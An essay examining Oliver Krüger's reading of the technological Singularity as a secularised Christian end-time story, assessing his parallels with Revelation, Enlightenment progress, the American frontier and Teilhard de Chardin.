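# Oliver Krüger on the Technological Singularity as Eschatology

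## Who is Oliver Krüger, and what is the Singularity he studies?

The technological Singularity is a predicted moment at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast and deep to foresee. Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, argues that this prediction is more a cultural idea than a technological one. He reads it as a story about the end of history and traces its parts to Christian expectation of the end of the world, to the Enlightenment's belief in progress and to the American frontier.

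### Krüger's work and method

Krüger studied sociology, archaeology and religious studies at Bonn from 1994 to 1999 and stayed for a doctorate on the religious and philosophical background of the hope for immortality through machines. According to the University of Fribourg's *Oliver Krüger* page, he then worked at Heidelberg on the role of the internet in the Wicca movement, studied alternative American funerals at Princeton from 2005 to 2007, and took up the Fribourg chair in 2007. His work on funerals connects to his doctoral topic through cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. His publication list, *Publikationen & Vorträge*, includes several articles on cryonics as a branch of American funeral culture.

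The thesis came out as a book in 2004 under the title *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* (Virtuality and Immortality), and the German Association for the History of Religion gave it a prize. The first edition's subtitle mentioned only "the visions of posthumanism", while that of the revised edition, Krüger (2019), *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, names God, evolution and the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published the book that made the Singularity famous a year after the first edition, so the idea became central to Krüger's subject while he was studying it. An English version, Krüger's *Virtual Immortality*, followed in 2021. Krüger (2021), *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, and *The future never dies* (2024) are articles that give the argument in short form. The 2024 article also covers how religious and secular views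 of the future depend on each other.

Krüger writes a history of ideas about the future. In his 2021 article, he wants to identify the cultural, religious and philosophical elements that went into the Singularity, since he thinks the same values are at work in wider technical and political debate about AI. He says explicitly that he is not evaluating the Singularity scientifically or asking whether engineers could bring it about. But he words his thesis more strongly than this method allows when he calls the Singularity cultural "rather than" technological. A historian who leaves feasibility open can show that it is a cultural idea, but hardly that it isn't also a technological one.

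Krüger uses three terms from the study of Christianity throughout his work. Eschatology is teaching about the last things: the end of history, judgment and what follows. An end-time story is apocalyptic if signs and catastrophe come before a new world. Salvation history is the Christian view of history as a divine plan that leads to redemption. The Revelation of John, the last book of the New Testament, illustrates all three. It is eschatological because it describes the end of history. It is also apocalyptic, because prophecies and destruction come first, then a final battle against Satan and the Last Judgment, and after that the New Jerusalem, a perfect city. Christians read it as part of salvation history when they take it as the closing chapter of a plan that God began with the creation.

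### Transhumanists and posthumanists

Many writers use "transhumanist" for anyone who wants technology to carry humanity beyond its present condition. Krüger objects, and separates transhumanism from what he calls technological posthumanism. (Art and cultural studies have a posthumanism of their own, which is a different thing.)

Krüger argues first from the origins of transhumanism and posthumanism. Transhumanism began in California in the 1960s around the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who called himself FM-2030, the psychedelic campaigner Timothy Leary and the cryonics advocate Robert Ettinger. The Extropians, a group around the philosopher Max More, grew out of it in the late 1980s, and in 1998 Nick Bostrom, David Pearce and others founded the World Transhumanist Association. The posthumanists are a handful of authors who have been writing since the mid-1980s: the roboticist Hans Moravec,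 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Frank Tipler and Kurzweil. They argued from cybernetics, the theory of control and communication in animals and machines, and Krüger finds no reference to the transhumanist movement in their work before the early 2000s.

Transhumanism and posthumanism also differ in content. Transhumanists focus on how humans can develop themselves, through smart drugs, life-prolonging diets, better prostheses and perhaps cryonics. In posthumanism, robots and artificial intelligences take over as the carriers of evolution, and human immortality inside a computer is, in Krüger's phrase, "a welcome side effect". The procedure comes from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), in which a machine scans a brain in detail, the person continues as a simulation in a computer's memory, and biological humanity slowly dies out. Minsky supplied the premise that makes such a transfer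 conceivable, that a human being is already a kind of information-processing machine.

The division helps to sort the early texts, but Kurzweil is hard to place in it. He co-wrote two guides to living long enough to live forever and, according to Krüger, takes 150 vitamin pills a day, which is transhumanist practice. The Singularity belongs to both camps, and its main sources come from outside both.

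### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's forecast

"Singularity" was first a mathematical term. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter on Kurzweil, explains that it means a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value grows towards infinity. For example, the function 1/x has a singularity at zero, because the result gets larger as x approaches zero and is undefined at zero.

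Post- and transhumanists trace the technological use of the word "singularity" to John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer who died in 1957. The evidence is one sentence in an obituary, Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, which recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam, a mathematician and a friend of 25 years, was paraphrasing, and he does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. He also does not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, rather than the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered the essence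 of the Singularity.

That part came from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. His 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The core argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
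2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that humans design, itself included.
4. Its successors could do the same, and the result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention humans need to make.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth also depends on an assumption Good took for granted, that each improvement in the designer doesn't make the next one so much harder to find that the process stalls. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

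Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Vinge includes this condition when he quotes the passage, but Krüger ends his quotation just before it, which makes Good seem more of a pure prophet than he does in his essay. A 1962 piece that Krüger cites does support this portrait. In it, Good expected Russian and American ultraintelligent machines to merge into a single world government and keep the peace.

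Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machines more intelligent than humans. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and died in 2024. By his own later account, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a short article in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that nobody could see past that point in history any more than into "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. In physics, a singularity is a place where matter is so compressed that the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. It is surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary from behind which no light escapes, and Vinge later used this image as well. In 1983 he was partly describing a professional difficulty. He complained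 that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later he made a forecast of it, at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. Within thirty years there would be the means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly after that the human era would end. Vinge saw four routes:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
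- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
- links between humans and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Largely for that reason, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy that it would be a break from earlier progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that do this at much higher speeds would surpass humans as humans surpass animals, and they would create still more intelligent minds at shorter and shorter intervals.

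Vinge warned that the Singularity could lead to human extinction. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. He also thought the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 could have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and progress might level off before any machine became more intelligent than humans.

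But Vinge adds that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Krüger calls this a tautology, which is unfair, because Vinge immediately supports it with an argument about incentives. He says every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a state which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. One can doubt that rivalry is always so strong.

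### Kurzweil's law, epochs and date

Kurzweil, born in 1948, studied under Minsky, founded several technology companies and became a director of engineering at Google in 2012. His case rests on a general law of history. Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, describes a feedback loop in which each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to move faster. Humans, a product of biological evolution, created technology and now use it to make better technology. The rate of progress therefore grows exponentially, and he adds that the exponent itself grows. Kurzweil treats Moore's Law, the observation that the power of computer chips doubles about every two years, as one late instance of this pattern.

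Such a curve never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous, but its value is finite on every date, even if the exponent also grows exponentially. To become infinite by a certain date, the quantity would need doubling times that shrink fast enough. For example, if one doubling took two years, the next one year, the next half a year, and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Kurzweil's Singularity is therefore a metaphor for the point where humans can no longer keep up.

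The law also gives history a direction. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the past and future of the universe into six epochs:

1. physics and chemistry;
2. biology and DNA;
3. brains;
4. technology;
5. the merger of human technology with human intelligence;
6. "The Universe Wakes Up", in which intelligence spreads from Earth through the cosmos.

This is a teleology, a view on which the process moves towards a goal.

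Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity will come in 2045. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he says machines will gain access to their own design and improve it in ever quicker cycles, until unenhanced humans can no longer follow. He expects the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. This precision is a little deceptive, because AI Impacts' analysis of the forecast, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds it unclear why a profound break should come at a factor of a billion, when his predictions for the early 2030s look disruptive enough. In 1999 Kurzweil had expected humans and machines to merge by 2099, and Krüger reads the newer date as the same promise brought forward by half a century.

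### The features Krüger finds

From Vinge and Kurzweil Krüger draws up a list of what has become standard in the idea:

- Von Neumann and Good count as its originators.
- It brings radical and rapid change.
- It follows from the evolution of life.
- It will come in any case.
- It goes together with superintelligent computers.
- Humans can take part by merging with computers.
- Nobody can predict what happens afterwards.
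- It makes human immortality possible.
- The technological Singularity and the singularities of cosmology complement each other.

The last item owes most to Tipler, for whom the universe ends in a final singularity that he identifies with God.

No single author fits the whole list. Kurzweil holds that "it will come in any case", whereas Vinge spent a page on how the Singularity might not happen. From 1983 onwards, Vinge stressed that what lies beyond the Singularity is unpredictable. Kurzweil repeats this, but then describes a sixth epoch that follows it. He is also more guarded about immortality than the list suggests, since he promises that people will live as long as they want but says this is not quite the same as living forever. Krüger acknowledges some of these differences. He places Tipler at the Christian end of a spectrum and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the atheist end. Yudkowsky is an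 AI researcher whose *Singularitarian Principles* of 1999 called for a sharp line between the Singularity and religion. Krüger says that Vinge and Kurzweil move around between the two ends.

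## How does the Singularity resemble religious end-time belief, and where does it differ?

Krüger says there is "no question" that the Christian end of days influenced the Singularity as an idea about time. He supports this with a list of similarities, and he also names several differences. A similarity supports his case only if it appears in Vinge's or Kurzweil's work and would be missing from an ordinary forecast of great change. A warning about nuclear war, for example, also has signs, a turning point and people who sound the alarm, but we can explain it without Christianity.

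### Release from age, illness and death

In Revelation 21, a voice from heaven promises that there will be no more death, mourning or pain. Kurzweil promises much of this through technology. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls death a tragedy and describes three "bridges" away from it. First, a health programme would keep people alive until biotechnology matures. Biotechnology would then keep them alive until nanotechnology and human-level AI arrive. Finally, robots the size of blood cells would correct errors in DNA and reverse ageing. Krüger thinks this corresponds to the Christian hope of salvation, and most closely in the work of Tipler, who expects a resurrection of the dead.

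The promise of eternal life is one of Krüger's strongest parallels between the Singularity and religious end-time belief, since warnings about nuclear war include no such promise. But the hope isn't only Christian. A 2013 essay in The Kenyon Review contrasts the "this-mind" immortality of the Near Eastern religions with Hinduism and Buddhism, in which consciousness and personality do not carry over from one life to the next. Kurzweil wants the same person to go on living, so his hope resembles that of Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

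The resemblance is also weaker in the details, since Christians expect to die and rise again, while Kurzweil's readers hope not to die at all. Paul's first letter to the Corinthians is closer to that hope than Revelation is, because Paul writes that not everyone will die but everyone will be changed, "in the twinkling of an eye". Vinge writes that the old rules may disappear "in the blink of an eye", but the idiom is too common to prove that he borrowed it from Paul. He is less sure than Kurzweil that immortality would be good. He thinks a mind that never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that did grow might feel little sympathy for the person it once was.

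### The end of the human era

Krüger calls the analogy with the apocalypse "ambiguous" because the Singularity is part progress and part catastrophe. In his reading, it joins the downfall of human beings to the promise of "death followed by resurrection", as Christian salvation history does. This distinguishes it from doctrines of steady progress, which include no downfall, and from stories of total annihilation, in which nothing comes afterwards.

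The formula fits Moravec, who describes humanity dying out while human minds continue in computers. It doesn't fit Vinge and Kurzweil, the two main writers on the Singularity, as well. Vinge describes a downfall but doesn't treat the promise as certain. He suspects that extinction may not even be the worst outcome, given how humans treat animals. Kurzweil makes the promise but expects no downfall. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book, he writes that biological intelligence will not end and that civilization will remain human. He also expects continuous progress through "a great many small steps" instead of a leap, which conflicts with Krüger's claim that the Singularity is not continuous progress.

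Vinge and Kurzweil give an enemy little role in their accounts of the Singularity. Bishop (2021), in *The Coming Kingdom*, quotes a definition of apocalypticism that includes a struggle between good and evil, which God has revealed to be nearly over. In Revelation, the enemy is Satan, and the outcome of the final battle is never in doubt. Vinge thinks the new era would be too different to fit the "classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate minds that do not change. Kurzweil warns that the Singularity will also give more power to destructive impulses, so he leaves the outcome partly open.

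Geraci, a scholar of religion who studies popular books on robotics, finds that their authors mostly reject God but use Jewish and Christian themes of salvation to give their books authority. In his reading, the opposition between the machine and the slow, mortal body takes the place of the missing struggle between good and evil. Kurzweil's complaints about frail "version 1.0 biological bodies" lend this some support, although a doctor could make the same complaint without any such dualism.

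### Signs that the end is near

The signs of the end fill Revelation 4 to 20. A lamb opens seven seals, for example, and the first four release riders who bring conquest, war, famine and death. Krüger sees a counterpart in Kurzweil's milestones, which become more precise from book to book. In 2005 Kurzweil expected:

- supercomputers with enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010;
- the same power in a personal computer by about 2020;
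- good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s;
- computers that pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell their conversation from a human's, by the end of the 2020s.

Krüger adds that Kurzweil evaluates his earlier predictions. According to Human Life Review, Kurzweil did so again in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Kurzweil also jokes about the genre. When a character in The Kurzweil Library's chapter asks what the harbingers will be, he tells her to watch for a million emails in her inbox.

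Vinge calls the signs of an approaching Singularity "symptoms". He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, eventually causing mass unemployment. He also thought radical ideas were spreading faster. They had once taken decades to become familiar, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months.

This likeness is easy to overstate. Any forecast of a gradual process includes signs, and those in Revelation work differently. Kurzweil's milestones are parts of the event he predicts, whereas the opening of a seal announces God's judgment but does not help build the New Jerusalem. Vinge also considers which symptoms to expect if the Singularity is *not* coming, such as hardware progress levelling off, and Revelation has no such list. Checking predictions has a biblical precedent in Deuteronomy 18, where a prophet whose word fails to come true did not speak for God, but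 weather forecasters also check their predictions, so the practice is not distinctively religious.

### A light too bright to look at

Kurzweil says that the Singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, so it is better to squint at it from the corner of the eye. Krüger, drawing on the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, compares this to a passage by the eleventh-century theologian Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote that he could not look directly into the light in which God dwells because it was too great and too bright for him. Anselm's passage reflects the doctrine that God is beyond description. The parallel is closer than Krüger's quotation shows, because Anselm goes on to describe a weak eye that sees by the light of the sun but cannot look at the sun itself.

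Still, the image is older than Christianity. In Plato's *Republic*, the prisoner who leaves the cave has to start with shadows and reflections before he can face the sun. Anselm and Kurzweil also look away for different reasons. Anselm thinks a finite mind cannot take in God, while Kurzweil expects people to become much more intelligent as they merge with their technology, and then to understand what they cannot understand now.

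Krüger's first difference concerns what comes after the transformation. Revelation 21 and 22 describe the New Jerusalem down to its measurements and its twelve gates, each made of a single pearl, while Vinge and Kurzweil say that nobody can predict what follows the Singularity. This is mostly true of Vinge, who says he has "only analogies" to offer, but not of Kurzweil, who describes the future in about as much detail as Revelation describes its city. In The Kurzweil Library's chapter he finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the event horizon, and elsewhere he points out that physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. He goes on to describe "foglets", tiny robots that link up to form any physical structure, and he writes dialogue for characters who live in 2048 and 2104.

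Christian texts differ on whether the promised future can be described. Paul writes that no eye has seen what God has prepared for those who love him, while John describes the future city in Revelation gate by gate. Krüger can therefore count the Singularity's obscurity as a likeness when he compares it with Anselm and as a difference when he compares it with Revelation. The tradition is so large that someone looking for a match will nearly always find one.

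### One event on a single line of time

Krüger finds it remarkable that posthumanists expect a single breakthrough to produce a single superintelligence that solves all of humanity's problems. He argues that many end-time prophecies depend on the same idea of time as a line with one revolutionary event on it. Kurzweil's rhetoric in *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006) supports this argument, as the article begins by claiming that humanity stands before "the most profound and transformative event" in its history.

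But a few lines later Kurzweil calls this event a "future period". In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues write of "an event or phase" and distinguish two scenarios: software minds that improve themselves in a runaway process, and humans who enhance themselves until they count as posthuman. Vinge allowed for four routes to the Singularity. Kurzweil expects computers to stop being separate objects and become a web that runs through bodies, brains and surroundings, rather than a single machine.

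Kurzweil's timeline starts with the first atoms and gives everything since then a direction. The Christian story from the creation to the Last Judgment has the same shape, which a warning about nuclear war lacks. This shape is more telling than the use of a timeline, since every dated forecast needs one.

### The herald

Krüger applies the sociologist Max Weber's phrase "charisma of an eschatological prophet" to Kurzweil. Weber used "charisma" to mean authority that rests on followers' belief in a person's extraordinary gifts. Kurzweil says he knew at the age of five that he would be an inventor, and he claims to have predicted the fall of the Soviet Union from the spread of decentralised communication. Krüger also points out that Kurzweil predicts the search for scientific knowledge will end in 2045, exactly a century after Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, declared science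 an "endless frontier". This makes Kurzweil the last prophet, "the seal of the prophets", since nothing would remain to prophesy after that.

Krüger's argument about the date is weak. He offers no evidence that Kurzweil had Bush in mind, and Kurzweil expects the search for knowledge to speed up after 2045, not end. "Seal of the prophets" is also the Qur'an's title for Muhammad, so the likeness, if it holds, is to Islam.

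Krüger's other evidence is Barry Ptolemy's documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009), which he reads as a modern saint's life. The film follows Kurzweil on his lecture tours and shows the actor William Shatner, the singer Stevie Wonder and the former Secretary of State Colin Powell praising him. Viewers learn about Kurzweil's loss of his father and his determination to live until the Singularity, but little about the idea itself. *Time* was kinder, calling the film "less authorized but more informative" than the one Kurzweil made from his own book. *i robot*, a magazine profile from the same period, portrays Kurzweil as a calm man in a dark suit who discusses his critics willingly and with respect.

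Krüger also gives too little weight to the ordinary reasons for Kurzweil's reputation. He mentions inventions and awards from the 1970s and 1980s, but Time lists 39 patents and a 1999 National Medal of Technology.

But other observers have had the same impression as Krüger. The New Republic titled its review of Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Prophet*. Kurzweil invites the comparison when he calls his discovery of the Singularity a "progressive awakening" and says that truly understanding it changes a person's view of life. This language of conversion seems to me better evidence for Krüger's view than either the film or the date.

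### Who gets saved

Krüger considers it a clear difference that Christian and Jewish salvation depends on a judgment of moral conduct, while the Singularity offers immortality to every living human being. In Revelation 20, for example, God judges the dead by what they have done, and anyone whose name is missing from the book of life ends in a lake of fire. Some believers object to immortality without moral judgment. Meridian Magazine's *can we become immortal and superintelligent by uploading our brains to supercomputers*, written for Latter-day Saints, contrasts the immortality that comes through Christ and moral transformation with one that people buy.

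The phrase "every living human being" goes too far, at least for Vinge, who doesn't guarantee anyone's survival and reports a reviewer's worry that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Kurzweil does promise the benefits to everyone, because he says the price of information technology falls by about half each year. By his account, a new product took about a decade to spread from the rich to almost everybody, and he expected that delay to shrink to two or three years by about 2025. Anyone who dies during the delay misses out, so outside Tipler's scheme people are still selected, by when they die instead of how they behave.

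Krüger says that universal salvation is found explicitly only among the Unitarian Universalists, and cites their Winchester Profession of 1803, in which God "will finally restore the whole family of mankind to holiness and happiness". He is wrong, because Christian theologians taught it about fifteen centuries earlier. Origen of Alexandria, who died around 254, taught a restoration of all things in which every rational creature returns to God. Historians disagree about how firmly he held this, partly because his main work on it survives in full only in a Latin translation that softened some passages. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, was more explicit. He compared punishment after death to a fire that separates gold from dross, expected it to end, and thought even the devil would be healed. Church authorities condemned Origen's version in the sixth century, but Gregory is still a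 saint. Krüger is also wrong to call the Universalists of 1803 "Unitarian Universalists", since they merged with the Unitarians only in 1961.

Kurzweil grew up a Unitarian, but Krüger sensibly warns against making much of this, because other advocates of the Singularity reach the same conclusion without that background. Christians have long disagreed about how many people will be saved, so the older history moves the difference Krüger sees from the number saved to moral change, which both sides thought necessary. Origen and Gregory thought God would save everyone because God would purify everyone, and the profession of 1803 names holiness before happiness. The Singularity would let people live past 2045 without becoming better people.

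### Trend lines instead of revelation

John says he received his vision from God through an angel, while Kurzweil uses graphs to support his predictions. Krüger accepts that post- and transhumanists mostly appeal to a mathematical theory of progress. Eden and colleagues call this the Argument from Acceleration because it assumes that technological progress will keep accelerating for at least several more decades. Like Jesus, Kurzweil teaches with a parable, but readers can check the arithmetic in his. A man owns a lake where lily pads double in number every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of the water, so he goes on holiday. After seven doublings, there are 128 times as many pads, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

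Bringsjord and two co-authors (2011) deny that the graphs make a difference. They call belief in the Singularity a matter of faith because, they argue, the abstract arguments for it fail and plain facts count against it. For example, they say a bright toddler "makes a mockery" of any computer that tries to hold a conversation. Krüger finds this polemical, and the example is outdated, since computers now converse fluently. Because observations of this kind could count for or against the forecast, there is reason not to call it faith.

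However, the trend lines bear directly only on the price of computing power. They provide less evidence about whether a machine can keep redesigning itself, and almost none about an end to death or a universe that wakes up. Kurzweil comes closest to Christian hope in these last two claims.

Krüger's comparison with Revelation leaves out a parallel to the awakened universe. *The Singularity*, an essay on posthumanism and theology, links Kurzweil to theosis, the Christian teaching that humans can become God or godlike. The essay opens with Paul's letter to the Romans, where the whole creation groans and waits for the children of God to free it from decay. In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, enhanced humans and their machines likewise transform the "dumb" matter of the universe. He describes evolution as moving ever closer to qualities people ascribe to God, such as unlimited knowledge, beauty and love.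 This parallel is much more specific than signs or a turning point, though Zoroastrians also expect a renewal of the whole world.

The same essay treats the capital S in "Singularity" as a hint of the sacred. That is a stretch for Vinge, at least, because he introduces the capital as a label "for the purposes of this paper". Most of the similarities to Christian hope are weaker in Vinge's essay than in Kurzweil's book. But Vinge too ends with God, borrowing the physicist Freeman Dyson's line that God is what mind becomes once it has grown beyond human comprehension.

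## Where does Krüger think the religious elements came from, and do they make it a religion?

Tipler acknowledges that he took his idea of God from a Jesuit philosopher. Krüger has evidence this strong for few of the other influences he describes. He mostly shows that an idea was common in Europe or America long before Vinge and Kurzweil wrote, which makes it plausible that they absorbed it but doesn't prove it.

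### Laws of progress

Krüger traces the belief that progress follows a law to the French Enlightenment. Bernard de Fontenelle thought knowledge was bound to grow, because each generation learns from the discoveries and mistakes of earlier ones. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre extended this to morals and happiness. The Marquis de Condorcet's sketch of the progress of the human mind, published in 1795, divides history into ten epochs, the last still to come. Kurzweil's six epochs have the same design.

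Condorcet, who was fiercely hostile to the Church, also expected medicine to lengthen human life with no definite limit, although he did not think people would become immortal. His secular hope of very long life came two centuries before Kurzweil, and it is at least as close to Kurzweil's "bridges" as anything in Revelation.

Krüger traces the further belief that progress speeds up to Francis Bacon, Adam Smith and Immanuel Kant. He also quotes the historian Edward Gibbon, who he says "predicted" that progress would be "infinitely slow in the beginning, and increasing by degrees with redoubled velocity". But Gibbon was describing the past, and his sentence continues that "ages of laborious ascent have been followed by a moment of rapid downfall". Gibbon was an optimist who thought it unlikely that any people would sink back into barbarism, but he did not propose a law that progress accelerates.

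Krüger's explanation of why acceleration appeals to people is more convincing. Slow, steady progress benefits only later generations, but if progress speeds up, people can hope to see the results themselves. Those who work for it can also expect a share, and this prospect was as attractive in 1795 as in 2005.

Krüger also traces the idea of acceleration to Christianity, drawing on the German scholar of religion Ernst Benz. Benz argued that believers who expect salvation soon also feel that history is accelerating towards it. Columbus, for example, was convinced that the world would end soon, and he saw the lands he reached as Satan's last empire, which Christians had to convert before the end. Similarly, in the Gospel of Mark, God shortens the last days for the sake of the chosen, although the acceleration Kurzweil describes comes from a feedback loop that does not depend on anyone outside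 history.

Krüger offers no evidence that Kurzweil took the idea of acceleration from either tradition. A more obvious source was the falling price of computing power, a trend that anyone who plotted it in the 1980s could see without having read Condorcet. But chip prices cannot explain why Kurzweil extended the curve back to the first atoms and forward to a universe that wakes up. Krüger's older sources are more useful for explaining that step.

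### The frontier

The American part of the story begins with the Puritans, who settled Massachusetts in the seventeenth century. For them the frontier separated a civilised, moral world from a wilderness, in which they included the native peoples. In the 1840s, supporters of westward expansion called it the "manifest destiny" of a nation that God had chosen to spread freedom and civilisation. Once settlers had occupied the West, people began to apply the idea of the frontier to science. In 1945 Vannevar Bush argued in his report *Science, the Endless Frontier* that the government had always opened new territory to its citizens and should now do the same in research. The report helped bring about the National Science Foundation, and American presidents have used the frontier metaphor ever since.

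Science fiction then moved the frontier into space. In the 1989 film *Star Trek V: The Final Frontier*, Captain Kirk crosses a barrier at the centre of the galaxy to look for God. Krüger concludes that Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil based the Singularity on the metaphor of the endless frontier. No human can cross this frontier, but for artificial intelligence it is the start of unlimited expansion into the universe, and humans may join it.

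Krüger does not quote any of the three using the word in this way. Vinge's own image was the black hole, and what mattered most to him was that no news comes out of one. A frontier is different, because settlers could look across it and send letters home from the other side. The spread through the cosmos that Kurzweil describes is much more like the settlement of a continent.

The best evidence for the frontier as a source is in a list of people at the front of Krüger's book. The physicist Gerard O'Neill designed space colonies in the 1970s and called his book about them *The High Frontier*. His work led to the L5 Society, which campaigned for such colonies and where many later transhumanists first met. This is a documented route from frontier language to the transhumanist movement, but not to Vinge's or Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity.

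### From Teilhard to the universe that wakes up

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, described evolution as a rise of consciousness in stages, from matter to life to thought. He believed that human thought forms a layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere, and that this layer is growing together. He thought radio, for example, already made every person present everywhere at once. He expected all minds to unite in God at the end of the world without losing themselves, and he called this goal the Omega Point. In his view, Christ is at its centre and only universal love can bring it about.

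Krüger finds only two passing remarks on media and computer technology in all of Teilhard's work. He thinks the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, a devout Catholic, made Teilhard relevant to the subject. The Jesuit Walter Ong, who studied at Saint Louis University while McLuhan was teaching there, linked Teilhard and McLuhan.

Tipler turned the Omega Point into physics. When the sun burns out, life can survive only by leaving the Earth, and it can do this in the form of computer simulations. It must then spread through the whole universe, because only then can it control how the universe collapses. As the collapse nears its final singularity, the speed of computation grows towards infinity, so life can process an infinite amount of information before the end. At that point it is present everywhere, knows everything and controls everything, and Tipler identifies this state with God. It also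 has the means to bring back everyone who ever lived as a simulation. Tipler kept Teilhard's name for the goal but left out Christ's role in reaching it. (The theory needs a universe that collapses, and astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion is speeding up.)

Moravec also borrowed openly from Teilhard. In 1999 he wrote that our actions lead to the "Omega Point" and credited Teilhard, though he misspelled the name. Krüger considers the reference superficial and suspects that Moravec got the idea from Tipler.

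Kurzweil is the important case, because he made the idea popular, and here Krüger claims more than he can show. He writes that Kurzweil "bluntly adopted" Tipler's colonised universe. Yet in his longer book he says that Kurzweil uses neither man's terms and names neither of them as a source. The borrowing is an inference from three facts:

- Kurzweil's epochs begin with matter, life and mind, as Teilhard's stages do.
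- His universe becomes one thinking computer, as Tipler's does.
- In 1999 he thought intelligent aliens probably existed. By 2005 he thought humanity was probably alone, which gave the Earth a cosmic task, and he cited the anthropic principle, the idea that the universe we observe must be one in which observers can exist.

Tipler's change of mind about aliens is the most telling of these. Tipler, who co-wrote a well-known book on the anthropic principle, had long argued that humanity is alone. The sequence from matter to life to mind is weak evidence, since any history of evolution would include it.

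Kurzweil could also have found the idea of a thinking universe in science fiction. In Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question* (1956), people keep asking a series of ever larger computers whether the universe must run down. Human minds finally merge with the last computer, which finds the answer after the stars have gone out and says "Let there be light". The story has both God and the computers that Teilhard's books lack. It is one of Asimov's most famous, and he called it his favourite, but Krüger considers it little known and therefore thinks science fiction an unlikely source.

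Krüger also says that Kurzweil equates the awakened universe with God. Kurzweil's own wording is a little more careful. In a conversation with Bill Gates that he prints in his 2005 book, he says such a universe is "about as close to God as I can imagine".

### Did progress replace providence?

If Krüger can rarely show that one author copied another, his case depends on how Christian the idea of progress already was when Kurzweil's generation inherited it. Historians and philosophers have argued about this for a century. John Bury, who wrote the first full history of the idea in 1920, strictly separated progress from providence. He thought progress had to follow from human nature. If it depended on the will of someone outside history, there would be no guarantee that it would continue, and it would be providence instead.

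The philosopher Karl Löwith and the theologian Rudolf Bultmann saw the modern idea of progress as a Christian idea in worldly form, a view known as the secularization thesis. In their account, people had once trusted God to lead history to salvation, and when that faith weakened, they trusted in progress instead. Löwith called the modern idea Christian in origin and anti-Christian in tendency.

Another philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, attacked the thesis in the 1960s. His objections were roughly these:

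1. In eschatology, an event breaks into history from outside. A theory of progress takes a pattern already visible in the present and extends it into a future that is still part of history.
2. Believers in progress expect humans to reach the goal by their own effort. Christian salvation depends on God's grace, which nobody can earn.
3. "Secularization" once meant the seizure of church property by the state. To call progress secularized theology is to treat modern thought as stolen goods.

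By these tests Kurzweil holds a theory of progress, since he extends present trends and expects people to build the result. Vinge is harder to classify because, in his account, humans build the first superhuman machine but can't control what happens to them afterwards. They are rather like people who hope for grace, but they have no assurance that anyone will grant it.

Krüger rejects both sides, objecting that Löwith, Bultmann and Blumenberg all treated anticlerical French writers as the standard case and assumed that their idea spread abroad, and that nobody traced in the sources how a religious theory became a secular one. He relies instead on historians of Britain and America, above all David Spadafora, who studied eighteenth-century British writers on progress. Most of these writers thought progress was God's plan. Joseph Priestley, a minister and one of the discoverers of oxygen, wanted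 better science, medicine and government as much as the French writers did. But he believed that God had planned these improvements and that people had a duty to use their God-given abilities to bring them about. Priestley saw progress and providence as one process, so his idea of progress did not replace a belief in providence.

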